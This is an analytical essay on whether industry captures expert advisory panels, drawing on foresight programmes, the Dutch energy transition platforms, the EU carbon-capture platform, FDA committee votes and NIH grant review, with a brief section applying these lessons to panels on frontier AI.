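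In December 2000, for example, the panel on information, communications and media published *Let's Get Digital*, with recommendations in 11 areas. The panel described data protection rules as a barrier to a market in which people would trade their data and attention for services, and wanted the law adapted to allow such trades. It also asked for taxes that would encourage technology start-ups and for competition policy to fit global markets. All this would have suited internet companies. But the panel also thought broadband was spreading too slowly under private initiative, and asked the government to study the effects of creating universal access itself. Established telephone companies would probably not have chosen that recommendation.

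Rader's simpler explanation for the list is that the panel was influenced by the stock exchange and the popular press, which were then preoccupied with e-commerce. A panel can thus end up close to an industry's position merely because its members follow the same news as the industry.

Havas and Weber attribute the weak results of the whole cycle to too many projects, the lack of a clear focus, and the absence of anyone in government who badly wanted a particular problem solved. Their explanation does not mention lobbying. Rader attributes the early end to changes at the Office of Science and Technology, chiefly a new chief scientist.

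Lobbying could also have played a part. Lobbyists may do well on a panel without a client, because nobody in government is waiting to use its work and ready to object if it is poor. If lobbying was to blame, the panels closest to well-organised industries should have produced the least useful work, whereas if the problem was the lack of a client, the crime prevention panel should have done better than the rest, since the Home Office paid for it. Havas and Weber judge the cycle as a whole, so we can't tell from their account which explanation is right.

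### Projects with a minister behind them

From 2002 the government replaced the standing panels with projects on subjects such as flooding, cyber crime and obesity. Each was to last 12 to 18 months and had a sponsoring minister, who usually chaired the group of stakeholders overseeing it. The programme had published 28 major projects by 2020, according to Foresight (2020), the government team that runs it.

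A project that closes after 18 months has little time to become an institution. Some projects also separated the people who represented interests from those who assessed the evidence. In a later project on the future of manufacturing, the minister chaired a stakeholder group of 34 from companies, government, unions and other organisations. A separate group of nine experts oversaw the work. Its members were mainly academics, though the chairman of a major British company led it. The project also commissioned 37 peer-reviewed evidence papers.

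PREST, a research institute at the University of Manchester, evaluated the third cycle in 2006 and concluded that the work had "directly informed national policies and programmes" (quoted in Cassingena Harper, 2013, *Impact of technology foresight*, an evidence review for the innovation foundation Nesta). The flooding project is the clearest example. The responsible ministry used it heavily for its long-term strategy, and the Treasury said it had made an important contribution to the 2004 spending review, which kept flood management funding high.

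PREST reported much less about industry. Drawing on its evaluation, Havas, Schartinger and Weber (2010) note in *The impact of foresight on innovation policy-making* that the private sector featured less prominently in this cycle. Effects on companies were also hard to trace because companies do not publish the relevant documents. There was only anecdotal evidence that participants from industry had found the events interesting and successful.

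The most commercial of the early projects looked for profitable uses of the electromagnetic spectrum, such as manufacturing with light. It had some influence on what the research councils and the trade department offered to fund. Fewer researchers and companies responded than the funders had expected, which suggests that the technology was not ready for the market. An optimistic panel can misdirect funding even if no company benefits.

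It is unclear whether the third cycle protected the programme from lobbying, because there is little evidence of how much lobbying went on before. The government also changed the number of projects, their length, their subjects, the role of business and the role of ministers at the same time, so nobody can separate the effects of each change. A sponsoring minister also brings a new risk. Havas and colleagues argue that political support should be strong but distant, because close support can threaten a panel's independence or make its findings look like party politics. A minister whose main concern is growth could tilt a project towards competitiveness even if no company asked for it.

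### Germany, Hungary and Sweden

Germany's research ministry launched Futur in 2001 to dilute the influence of experts by inviting non-experts to help set the national research agenda. An international panel evaluated the programme fairly positively in 2003 and recommended that it continue with its own budget. The ministry set up a fund for Futur's projects in 2004, but the programme ended in 2005 after a modest impact. Cassingena Harper reports that the overall verdict was critical, "particularly from firms".

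Firms may have disliked Futur because it reduced their influence or because its results were too vague to use, and the evidence doesn't show which. *Inclusive foresight* (Loveridge and Street, 2005) reports that attempts in Britain from 1998 to make foresight more inclusive also had mixed success.

Hungary's foresight programme, TEP, ran from 1997 to about 2001 and put independence first. Because of the country's history of central planning, the organisers had the participants run the programme rather than the agency that funded it. Some participants still suspected that it was central planning in disguise. The agency lacked the political weight to persuade the main ministries to act, and the government changed halfway through. Havas and Weber report that officials carried out only a few of the recommendations. In a survey with 62 responses, participants rated TEP's influence on research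 by industry and the public sector as quite weak.

TEP's wording stayed in use longer than its recommendations. Sentences and sometimes exact passages later appeared in transport policy, the national health programme and other strategies. According to the evaluators, this happened through participants' personal networks or because a suitable text was available when an official needed one. If a company had got a convenient paragraph into a TEP report, that paragraph might have entered government policy years later, when few people would have remembered who wrote it. Someone checking for capture a year after the panels finished would have missed it.

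Sweden's second foresight exercise ended in 2004. Havas and colleagues report from a 2005 evaluation that research organisations, consultancies and foundations, rather than industrial companies, appeared to be the main beneficiaries and users of the results. These three groups earn part of their income from research policy, so they have interests in it too. Some people also saw the final synthesis report as party-political, which damaged its credibility.

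Accounts of the Swedish evaluation differ on whether the exercise changed policy. Havas and colleagues found little sign of direct influence on political decisions. Cassingena Harper cites the same evaluation as evidence of a major shift in national research policy towards applied work. Both could be right, because the shift may have come from a research bill and an innovation strategy that the government was drafting at the same time. The Czech Republic instead had experts study which technologies were most important. Havas and Weber say that such studies tend to have more visible effects on particular decisions but leave out the views of citizens and campaign groups.

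### What the evaluators measured

Cassingena Harper reviewed programmes in over a dozen countries for Nesta and found few formal evaluations. Most were light, and some relied heavily on self-review. They focused on how efficiently the organisers ran an exercise and whether it met its own targets, such as new networks. None had conclusively shown an effect on a country's innovation or competitiveness. With these caveats, Cassingena Harper saw "some endorsement" for using foresight to set priorities. Havas and Weber (2016), in *The ‘fit’ between forward-looking activities and the innovation policy governance sub-system*, also complain that knowledge of how foresight affects innovation policymaking comes from single cases and evaluation reports, without systematic comparison.

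Few of these evaluators were looking for capture. They usually judged programmes like Britain's first cycle by the adoption of priorities and the growth of networks between industry and universities. A programme that industry had captured could score well on both. In Canada, a foresight exercise brought the marine industries together and helped to shape a new policy that treated the oceans as resources and opportunities. Cassingena Harper lists it among foresight's successes, along with a claim that it had already raised the industry's sales significantly. It may well have been a success, but this evidence doesn't show whether the policy also protected the oceans.

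The evaluators also belong to a small community. PREST helped write the 1992 blueprint for the British programme and evaluated its third cycle 14 years later. Luke Georghiou, who co-wrote the paper on co-nomination, and Cassingena Harper both served on the panel that evaluated TEP. The government's own foresight unit commissioned a further review of the British projects from the London School of Economics, *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme* (Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler, 2008), and at first kept it confidential. These ties don't discredit the findings, several of which were unflattering, but people who have built their careers on foresight may be slower than outsiders to ask whether an industry has taken it over.

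Almost all the evidence on capture in these programmes is therefore judgement, chiefly the Royal Society's anecdotes and the panel members' admission. The measurements cover other things, such as how many projects got money or how many forecasts came true. In Japan, which has surveyed experts since 1971, 60–70% of the predicted developments have happened in some form. To measure industry's influence, an evaluator could have compared companies' submissions with successive drafts of a panel's list of priorities, or compared the lists from panels with many business members with those from panels with few.

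The sponsors of Britain's second foresight cycle originally asked for an evaluation with quantitative indicators. They settled for a softer one because the panel members were unpaid volunteers and might have objected to the intrusion.

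## How did energy companies shape the panels that planned the move away from fossil fuels?

Britain's foresight panels mostly advised on new research, which threatened few of the companies that took part. Energy companies had more to lose in the 2000s, when the Dutch government and the European Commission asked them to help plan for much lower carbon emissions. Researchers interviewed participants in both efforts, and the minutes of the Commission's panel are public. These are probably the best-documented cases of incumbents advising on a threat to their own business.

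### How the Dutch government set up its panels

In 2001 the Dutch government adopted a "transition approach" to environmental policy, which aimed to replace whole systems, such as the energy supply, over about a generation. For energy, the goal was to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 40–60% below their 1990 level by 2030. *The transitions discourse in the ecological modernisation of the Netherlands* (Smith and Kern, 2007) identifies three parts of the approach. People would agree on a long-term vision, the government would support small experiments with alternatives, and policy would put pressure on established companies to change.

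The academics René Kemp and Jan Rotmans developed much of this in a 2000 project for the environment ministry. They recall in *Transitioning policy* (2009) that they advocated the idea. An official at the Ministry of Economic Affairs then told them that the ministry would handle the rest itself.

The ministry set up platforms on themes such as gas, electricity and transport, usually with 10 to 15 members. It turned to its existing contacts in the energy world and appointed a business person to chair each platform. The chair then invited the other members for their knowledge and ideas, and they weren't supposed to represent any interest. The British organisers of 1994 had considered only candidates nominated by several people, but the chair of a Dutch platform could pick members alone and so could only invite people he or she knew or had heard of.

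Smith and Kern obtained the lists of participants for the first six platforms:

| Platform | Business | Science | NGOs | Government and intermediary bodies | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green resources | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| New gas | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Chain efficiency | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Sustainable mobility | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| Sustainable electricity | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
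| Built environment | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| All six | 35 | 16 | 9 | 12 | 72 |

Business held almost half the seats overall, but a majority on only two of the six platforms. Its advantage came more from chairing them, since business people led all six and had chosen the other members, including the scientists. Only one environmental group, Stichting Natuur en Milieu, took an active part.

In 2005 the government added a Task Force to coordinate the platforms. Rein Willems, the head of Shell Netherlands, chaired it, and its 17 members included people from the power companies Essent and Electrabel and the gas company Gasunie. Duineveld, Dix and colleagues (2024) report in *Climate Obstruction in the Netherlands* that a lobby group of five multinationals, including Shell, had often supplied the chairs of government advisory committees since the 1980s.

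According to EDGE Funders, a network of grant-makers, the Task Force's mandate was to work out what part sustainable energy could play, which technologies would help, and what opportunities Dutch companies would gain. None of these questions was about which existing activities should shrink.

### What the Task Force recommended

The Task Force published its action plan in May 2006. It wanted to halve CO2 emissions by 2050 while the economy grew, raise the rate of energy saving to 1.5–2% a year, and create new business. It asked the government to double its spending on sustainable energy to €2 billion a year. The platforms eventually chose 31 "transition paths", including wind power, biofuels, greenhouses that produce energy, and "clean" fossil fuels.

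A second report followed in December 2006, while the parties were forming a new government. DutchNews' *Taskforce urges boost for nuclear power* (2006) reported that the Task Force asked for €6 billion, with €4 billion over four years for innovative technology and the rest for nuclear power and the underground storage of CO2. The Task Force argued that nuclear power and CO2 storage could get the country most of the way to the 2050 target 20 years early. The environmental group Milieudefensie objected that it would rather see people use less energy, and doubted that storage would work.

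Of the two additions, only CO2 storage came from the platforms. The gas platform, Platform Nieuw Gas (2006), had sent the Task Force advice in March from a working group called "Clean Fossil". Nuclear power was not among the platforms' paths, so in adding it the Task Force went beyond the bodies it was coordinating.

### The charge that energy companies dominated

Hendriks (2008), in *On inclusion and network governance*, found that industry and government elites dominated these partnerships at the expense of wider democratic engagement. *Policy design without democracy?* (Hendriks, 2009) adds that the prevailing view of how the process should work put expertise ahead of democracy. These criticisms are mainly about who was left out, which doesn't establish capture, because a panel can exclude the public and still give good advice.

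Smith and Kern criticise the policy itself. The ministry chose experiments by conventional commercial tests, such as whether businesses were likely to invest and whether demand was strong, and did little to put pressure on established companies through taxes or regulation. The policy therefore subsidised new projects without the part of the approach that would have cost those companies most.

Some of the people Smith and Kern interviewed blamed the companies for this. One of the researchers who had designed the approach said people from the existing energy industry were using the Task Force to control the process, and were obstructing radical change "more or less consciously". A representative of an environmental group saw the plan for a working group on carbon storage as a sign of "total corruption" by vested interests. Both speakers had a stake in the outcome. The 27 interviews ended in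 March 2006, two months before the Task Force published its first plan, so the two were judging its membership and early conduct.

But the designers made the milder part of this criticism themselves. In *Assessing the Dutch Energy Transition Policy*, Kemp, Rotmans and Loorbach (2007) concluded that established players had too great a role, although they still thought the approach useful. The official who directed the programme also acknowledged that incumbents dominated it, but did nothing to change it.

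It is much easier to support the claim that the incumbents' dominance risked capture than the claim that it amounted to capture. Kern and Smith (2008), in *Restructuring energy systems for sustainability?*, warned in their summary that the ministry's approach "risks capture by the incumbent energy regime". Later writers cite the paper for a stronger claim. Oxenaar and Bosman, for example, cite it when they write of incumbents "partially capturing" earlier transition policy.

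Kemp replied to the critics in 2010. He pointed out that the government had recruited the companies, and that the ministry had to work hard to persuade them to join. He also stressed how broad the programme was. Between October 2007 and December 2008, the government put €56 million into 86 projects across many of the paths. Kemp was defending an approach he had helped to design, but he also reported the criticisms and accepted that so many options might be too many for a small country.

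His first point counts against the idea that companies plotted to take over the panels, but it is little help in judging what their executives did after joining. The second is weaker than it looks, because an oil company loses little when a panel adds wind power to a list that already includes gas and carbon storage. A company would have more to fear from a carbon tax or a date for closing coal plants, and the programme left such measures to other parts of government.

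### Battery cars as a test

If the platforms favoured what their members already sold, we would expect them to have been slow to back technologies from outside. Battery cars fit this prediction. The push for them came from a coalition of campaign groups, the banks ING and Rabobank, the electric-car company Better Place and the power company Essent. The coalition lobbied ministers and parliament for special support and got it. The mobility platform thought hybrids were more promising, given the state of batteries, and considered the goal of a million battery cars by 2025 unrealistic, but it later cooperated.

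The platform's position was defensible at the time, as the number of hybrids in the Netherlands rose from 11,000 to 23,000 between 2008 and 2009. Since then, almost all the big carmakers have started shifting to electric cars. Milieudefensie's *System dynamics of the energy transition*, written for the group's lawsuit against Shell, credits Tesla with pushing them to shift, and argues that such disruptors often come from outside an industry because insiders overlook the possibilities.

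There is no sign that anyone on the platform tried to suppress battery cars. Its stated focus was on fuels and vehicles that would be commercially viable within two to four years, even though the whole programme was supposed to look decades ahead. With that horizon, a panel of disinterested professors might have passed over batteries too. (The mobility platform had no scientists among its 16 members.)

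Essent, an incumbent with a seat on the Task Force, campaigned for battery cars, which run on the electricity it sells. Incumbents from different industries often want different things, so a panel that includes several industries may be harder to capture than one that includes only the industry under threat.

### Why the panels can't take all the blame for Dutch emissions

The Netherlands made slow progress. Duineveld and colleagues report that its greenhouse gas emissions fell about 13%, from 220 million tonnes in 1990 to 191 million in 2017, and that it then ranked second to last in the European Union for renewable energy. By 2019 emissions were 18% below the 1990 level, according to *The Inconsistency in the Dutch Climate Transition Governance Approaches* (Vandermeer, 2022).

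The panels were at most a small part of the reason. The Task Force lasted less than two years, and the platforms' programme ran alongside production subsidies, agreements with industry and European emissions trading. Companies also had more direct ways to get what they wanted. In the early 1990s, long before the platforms existed, the heads of Shell and other large companies lobbied the prime minister against a proposed energy tax, which business and the Ministry of Economic Affairs blocked at the time. The state had its own reason to go slowly, because it earned about €417 billion from natural gas over some sixty years.

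Later events also make it hard to blame incumbents' participation alone. Shell, BP, ExxonMobil and Gasunie took part in the talks that led to a national climate agreement in 2019. Duineveld and colleagues argue that this helped high emitters delay regulation and win subsidies instead. Yet the International Energy Agency's *The Netherlands 2024* (2024) describes the Dutch energy transition as "accelerating rapidly". The 2019 agreement came with binding targets for 2030, which may have mattered more than which companies took part in the talks.

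### The Zero Emissions Platform

Around the same time, the European Commission was asking industry for a plan to clean up coal and gas. From 2002 it promoted "European Technology Platforms", forums in which companies and others agree on a vision and research priorities for one technology. The members, mostly companies, pay most of the costs. The Zero Emissions Platform, launched in 2005, dealt with carbon capture and storage, in which a power station or factory captures its CO2 and stores it permanently deep underground. If this can be done cheaply, power companies can keep burning coal.

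A 2013 case study examined the platform unusually closely, using policy documents, the platform's own publications, minutes of its working groups, and 11 interviews with platform staff and Commission officials. The study was exploratory and did not measure how far the platform changed EU policy.

Most of the platform's members were equipment suppliers, power companies, or oil and gas companies. The Commission thought a body made up mostly of companies would lack credibility on its own, so it required environmental groups to take part before it would officially recognize the platform. It had not required this of earlier platforms. One official hoped the groups would bring a more neutral view and press for tighter monitoring of stored CO2.

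The Commission also wanted joint recommendations. Each camp had a representative whose job was to get its members to agree on something they could all support. One person from the platform said it "doesn't help anything" to hear that five power companies are for a proposal, ten are against and five are in the middle.

Greenpeace took part in the preparations and then withdrew. According to the platform's minutes for December 2006, Greenpeace felt that the Commission was pushing too hard for carbon capture without listening to environmental groups. WWF left soon afterwards. Greenpeace worried about leaks, but it also argued in 2008 that carbon capture could prolong the world's dependence on fossil fuels and discourage investment in renewable energy. The platform existed to agree on how to develop carbon capture, so members who doubted that it should be developed at all had little role there.

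The Commission had brought in environmental groups partly as a check on industry, but those that stayed generally supported the technology, and industry used their names to win over the public. In September 2007 the platform's communication team noted that the platform was "not a credible body" to deliver its message and that an environmental group would be more credible. The platform's leaflets presented its advice as the joint view of European industry, environmentalists, scientists and geologists. According to one leaflet, renewable energy could not yet "sustain even a basic standard of living".

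### How forced consensus hides disagreement

Suppose that a panel has 20 members, of whom 14 favour a technology and six oppose it. If the panel publishes a vote, the minister sees that it split 14 to six. If it has to produce a single agreed report, the six have three options:

1. **They can refuse to sign.** This gives them real power if the panel can't report without them. The majority then has to offer concessions, and the rule protects the minority.
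2. **They can sign a compromise.** The minister sees 20 people in agreement and can't tell that six of them had serious doubts.
3. **They can leave.** The minister sees 14 people in agreement, and the panel contains no one who would object to the next report.

Critics can gain leverage by threatening to leave a panel only if it can't carry on without them. The Commission's condition might have given the environmental groups on the Zero Emissions Platform a veto if they had all acted together, but the platform needed only some environmental groups, not any particular one. When Greenpeace and WWF walked out, it kept its official status and its claim to speak for environmentalists. A group considering following them would have known that it would lose its access to officials and probably change nothing.

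Forced consensus can therefore produce one-sided advice without anyone lying or applying pressure. It also erases evidence of disagreement, so later readers can't tell a report everyone agreed on from one whose opponents gave up. Industry can benefit from this without a majority, as long as it is more comfortable with the existing premise than its critics are.

Companies also make concessions under such a rule. The three camps on the platform had different interests, and the power companies disagreed among themselves, so the final recommendations probably weren't any one company's first choice. But all the companies could accept the premise, which Greenpeace rejected, that Europe would keep burning fossil fuels.

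### Did either case amount to capture?

Carpenter and Moss's test requires that policy shifted away from the public interest and that industry deliberately helped cause the shift. The two cases fall short on different parts of this test.

Dutch policy seems to have become less demanding between 2001 and 2006. The 2001 plan aimed for a cut of 40–60% by 2030 and called for pressure on established companies. By 2006 the aim was a cut of half by 2050, and most of the pressure had gone. Evidence that companies caused this is missing. DutchNews describes the 2050 target as part of the Task Force's original assignment. If so, the Task Force didn't choose it, but Kemp and Rotmans write that the programme's goals came out of discussions with the platforms.

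The ministry may not have needed pressure from industry. Smith and Kern found that it adopted the transition approach partly because it saw an opportunity for Dutch business. A civil servant from the rival environment ministry, quoted by Duineveld and colleagues, was harsher: "If industry didn't want it, the Ministry of Economic affairs didn't want it". This may have been cultural capture, or the ministry may have been doing what it believed was its job, looking after the economy.

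The evidence of intent is much stronger for the Zero Emissions Platform. The minutes of an early meeting list "sell CCS" (carbon capture and storage) among the communication team's possible aims. The platform asked for 10 to 12 large demonstration plants, a legal framework for storing CO2, and a place for carbon capture in the EU's emissions trading system, which makes companies pay for what they emit. The EU adopted all three, with a goal of up to 12 plants.

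But the EU might have done so anyway. Political support for carbon capture was growing from about 2005 in the EU and several member states, and Greenpeace complained about the Commission's own enthusiasm. The Commission may have recognised the platform because it already wanted the technology. Commission officials disagreed about how much the platform mattered. Some called it purely a research adviser, while others said it gave companies a way to reach officials in other areas of policy.

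The plants did not materialise. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2018 that the EU's two main funding programmes had failed to get carbon capture working at commercial scale, partly because the price of carbon had been too low. The companies didn't get the new industry they had asked for, but they could still have gained if the prospect of carbon capture made coal more acceptable in the meantime. Showing this would require evidence that governments approved coal plants or dropped climate measures because they expected carbon capture to arrive.

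The public interest is also in dispute here. Many plans for limiting climate change include carbon capture, so a panel with no industry members might well have recommended it. *Capture of the Dutch Sustainability Transition* (van Rossum, 2016) describes how the Dutch government approved a carbon storage project by Shell, then blocked it after environmental groups mobilised citizens and worked with local governments. Shell lost even though the Task Force had recommended storage. Whether blocking the project served the public depends on whether the project was a good idea, and van Rossum accepts that nobody can define the public interest objectively.

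### Where frontier AI differs from energy

An AI panel could easily repeat these arrangements. A government might ask a senior figure from a large developer to chair the panel and invite its other members, then insist on a single agreed report. The nearest equivalent of carbon storage would be a technical safeguard that developers add to each model, without limiting how many models they build or how fast. Such safeguards may be what the public needs, just as carbon storage may be. A panel that recommends them should cause concern mainly if it never considered slower development or limits on use.

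AI companies' interests are harder to predict, however. Shell and the coal-burning power companies had an old business to protect, and it was fairly obvious which measures would hurt them. AI developers are building the new technology in a market that is still taking shape, and they may want either weak rules or strict ones that shut out newcomers. A government therefore can't assume that an AI panel dominated by large developers will recommend doing too little.

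Outsiders could also check the energy panels' results more easily, because anyone could look up Dutch emissions and the share of renewable energy and see that the country was behind. No comparable figure exists for the danger from AI systems, and the developers hold much of the evidence.

Finally, energy systems change slowly enough for others to correct a panel's mistakes. The battery-car coalition could bypass the mobility platform and appeal to parliament, and the Dutch government could adopt binding targets 13 years after the Task Force's first plan. Frontier AI changes within months, so if a panel overlooks something important, developers may have released several generations of models before outsiders can get the advice changed.

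## Does who sits on a panel change what it advises?

The energy panels issued joint reports, so nobody can compare how members with and without company ties judged the same question. Researchers can make that comparison at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. In difficult cases it consults a committee of outside experts, who question FDA staff and the company seeking approval and then vote. Public transcripts show how members voted and which financial ties they declared. The FDA doesn't have to take the committee's advice, but Canen and Iaryczower (2024) report in *Innovation Adoption by Committee* that the agency follows it in full 84% of the time.

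In 2005 an advisory committee judged whether the painkillers Celebrex, Bextra and Vioxx were safe enough to sell. It voted 17 to 13 for Bextra and 17 to 15 for Vioxx. Ten of the advisers had ties to drug companies, and they voted 9 to 1 for each of those two drugs. Without their votes, according to Columbia Journalism Review, the committee would have voted 12 to 8 to withdraw Bextra and 14 to 8 to keep Vioxx off the market. Reporters picked out this meeting because it looked bad, so it is weak evidence about committees in general.

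### Four years of drug votes

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined all 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict. Recusals occurred in about 1% of members' appearances.

The researchers studied votes on one yes-or-no question from each of 76 meetings about a specific product. They compared people with and without conflicts within the same meeting, so that a good drug's popularity wouldn't distort the result. This excluded unanimous votes and meetings where nobody had a conflict. People with a tie to any affected company were 10% more likely to vote for the drug.

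The effect came from ties to the sponsor's competitors, even though a rejection would usually have served those competitors' interests. Ties to the sponsor showed no clear effect, but only 11 meetings were usable for that comparison. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened out the worst sponsor ties, or that a tie to any drug company is a sign of general sympathy for the industry. The second explanation resembles Kwak's cultural capture.

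Removing everyone with a conflict would not have reversed the result of any of the 76 votes. It would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at only 8, but much of that imbalance is arithmetic. If a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug and three members with conflicts are removed, the margin shrinks from 12 to 9 whether or not those three were biased. Up to half of the votes were unanimous in the drug's favour.

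### Ties to one company and ties to several

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. This was enough to distinguish members with ties only to the sponsor from members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors.

Lurie and colleagues report relative risks, which compare the probabilities of a yes vote, while Pham-Kanter reports odds ratios, which compare the odds (the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no). To make the results comparable, the last column shows how often members with each tie would vote for a drug if members without ties were evenly split.

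| Study | Member's tie | Estimate | Uncertainty | Yes votes, if 50% without the tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lurie and colleagues | Sponsor | Relative risk 0.74 | 0.39 to 1.39 | 37% |
| Lurie and colleagues | Competitor | Relative risk 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 | 60% |
| Lurie and colleagues | Any affected company | Relative risk 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 | 55% |
| Pham-Kanter | Sponsor only | Odds ratio 1.49 | p = 0.03 | 60% |
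| Pham-Kanter | Sponsor and competitors | Odds ratio 1.16 | p = 0.48 | 54% |
| Pham-Kanter | Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | Odds ratio 4.97 | p = 0.005 | 83% |

A doctor who advises only the sponsor has more to lose by annoying it than one who also works for three of its rivals. For the doctor with several clients, approval of one client's drug may also reduce another's sales. This would explain why exclusive ties matter more. But the evidence that ties to several companies are harmless is weak. A p-value of 0.48 implies that the true odds ratio could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.8, a range that includes the estimate for exclusive ties.

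Companies also tend to invite doctors who already like their drugs onto their advisory boards, so even the large effect for advisory boards doesn't prove that money changed anyone's vote. The cause may not matter to an official choosing panel members, since the vote leans the same way in either case. It would matter if the official hoped to remove the bias by having a member drop a consulting contract a month before the meeting.

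In a later study, Cooper and Golec (2019) found a weak link between conflicts of interest and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than their financial ties did. After Congress passed a law in 2007 that effectively excluded members with conflicts, the average expertise of members fell sharply and they voted for approval more often. If company-funded members had been pushing drugs through, one would expect approval votes to become less common. But the FDA also changed its voting procedure that year, so it's hard to know which change was responsible.

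Both sides of this debate have backers with a stake in it. The 2006 study came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. Golec had earlier worked on a report for a university institute funded by a former drug company chief executive, according to the National Center for Health Research's *FDA Panels*.

A member's employer may matter too. Canen and Iaryczower analysed 10,389 votes from 2007 to 2020 and found that, on the same question about a product, government scientists were about 6 percentage points less likely to vote yes than members who worked for neither government nor research institutions. These differences between members were small compared with the differences between cases.

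### Speakers, patient representatives and later payments

The evidence is more consistent for public speakers at committee meetings. In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies and found mixed results for members' votes, but the odds of favourable testimony were 3.0 to 6.1 times as high among public speakers with financial conflicts as among other speakers. Some of this is self-selection, since satisfied patients have a reason to come. But Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which sponsors flew speakers in, so companies also chose some of the speakers.

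The committees also have seats for patients and consumers, who rarely take money from companies themselves. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) looked instead at the advocacy groups these representatives belong to. At 38% of the meetings they studied from 2013 to 2022, a patient or consumer representative was active in a group with drug company funding. At 11%, the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review. They did not test whether this affected votes. Still, counting these seats as a balance to industry would overestimate the balance at some of these meetings.

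A declaration of current interests can't reveal what a member will earn later. Piller (2018), in *Hidden conflicts?*, an investigation for the journal Science, traced company payments to 107 doctors who had advised on 28 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014. The money came from the makers of those drugs or from competitors:

| Later payments and research support | Doctors |
| --- | --- |
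| None | 41 |
| Up to $10,000 | 26 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 14 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 19 |
| Over $1 million | 7 |

The oncologist Vinay Prasad, quoted in Medical Xpress (2018), thinks advisers can foresee such rewards: "It's in their best interest to play nice with the companies." But the FDA looks for leading specialists, as do companies that need consultants or someone to run a trial, so many of the 107 advisers might have earned the same money without joining a committee. Showing that companies reward favourable votes would require comparing later payments to similar specialists who voted yes, voted no or never served.

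### When insiders are both biased and better informed

Excluding people with a stake in the outcome also removes their knowledge from the panel. Li (2017) measured the effects of both bias and expertise in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, a study of the US National Institutes of Health, where committees of working scientists score grant applications. A reviewer may want the money to go to their own field, but they also know that field better than others do.

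In a 2013 draft, Li used data on almost 100,000 applications and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Simply comparing applicants with and without close reviewers would have been misleading, because good scientists get more citations.

Li therefore used a difference between two kinds of reviewers on the committees. Some serve four-year terms, while others come in temporarily as needed. The two groups have similar scientific qualifications, but the long-serving reviewers have more influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of long-serving ones. Each additional long-serving reviewer who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as raising the application's quality by a quarter of a standard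 deviation.

That increase could come from bias or from expertise. To separate the two, Li needed to know how good the applications were, including those the NIH rejected. Applicants had often nearly finished the research before they applied, so many published it even without the grant. Li matched application titles to later papers and counted citations, using only papers that came out too soon for the grant to have affected them.

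Bias and expertise should produce different patterns. Suppose that reviewers from other fields fund 30% of strong applications and 10% of weak ones. Close reviewers might fund 35% and 15% if they were only biased, which would help both groups, or 35% and 5% if they were only better informed, which would help strong applicants and hurt weak ones. Li found both patterns. Applicants with close reviewers did better than their quality warranted, but the link between quality and funding was also over 50% stronger for them.

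The knowledge helped slightly more than the bias hurt. In the draft, Li estimated that ignoring these connections would have lowered the quality of the research the NIH funded by 2–3%. The published version says the benefits of expertise only "weakly" dominate the harm from bias. This fits the theory of biased advice from which Li derived the test. In that theory, a moderately biased adviser who knows a lot can be more useful than an impartial one who knows little.

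There are reasons to be cautious about this result. If a whole field overrates some line of research, its reviewers will fund that research and its scientists will cite it, so Li's method would count a shared mistake as good judgement. In *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (American Economic Association, 2017), Li also said that a clubby field may put off newcomers, an effect that doesn't appear in the citations of existing applicants. Insiders also aren't always lenient. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016) cites an experiment with blinded review in which reviewers gave harsher evaluations to work closer to their own.

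### How much one seat is worth

The effect of one biased member also depends on how a panel turns its members' opinions into advice. Suppose a panel of 15 has to recommend how strict a safeguard should be, on a scale from 0 (no safeguard) to 10. Eight members favour 6 and seven favour 3. Someone then replaces one of the eight with a person who favours 3.

| Rule | Original advice | After one replacement | If the original seven ask for 0 instead of 3 |
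| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Average of all members | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Unanimity | Either side can block | Either side can block | Either side can block |

Under majority rule, a single appointment halves the recommended strictness, but only because the panel is evenly split. If 11 members had favoured 6, halving the strictness would have taken four replacements. The 2005 vote on Vioxx was almost as close as the example, since replacing one supporter with an opponent would have produced a tie. In the 76 votes that Lurie and colleagues studied, the margins were wide enough that the members with conflicts did not change the result.

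Averaging makes each appointment less valuable but gives members a reason to exaggerate. If the seven pretend to want no safeguard, they pull the average down to 3.2, close to what they actually want. The NIH averages its reviewers' scores, then funds applications in order of score until the money runs out, so a small shift in the average can determine whether an application near the cut-off is funded.

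Under unanimity, a single member on either side can block agreement, so the balance of seats matters much less than what happens if the panel fails to agree. If failure means no safeguard, members who favour 6 end up six points from what they want, while those who favour 3 end up only three points away. The stricter side has more to lose from deadlock and so more reason to give way. A company that would lose a vote 14 to 1 could still do quite well under this rule.

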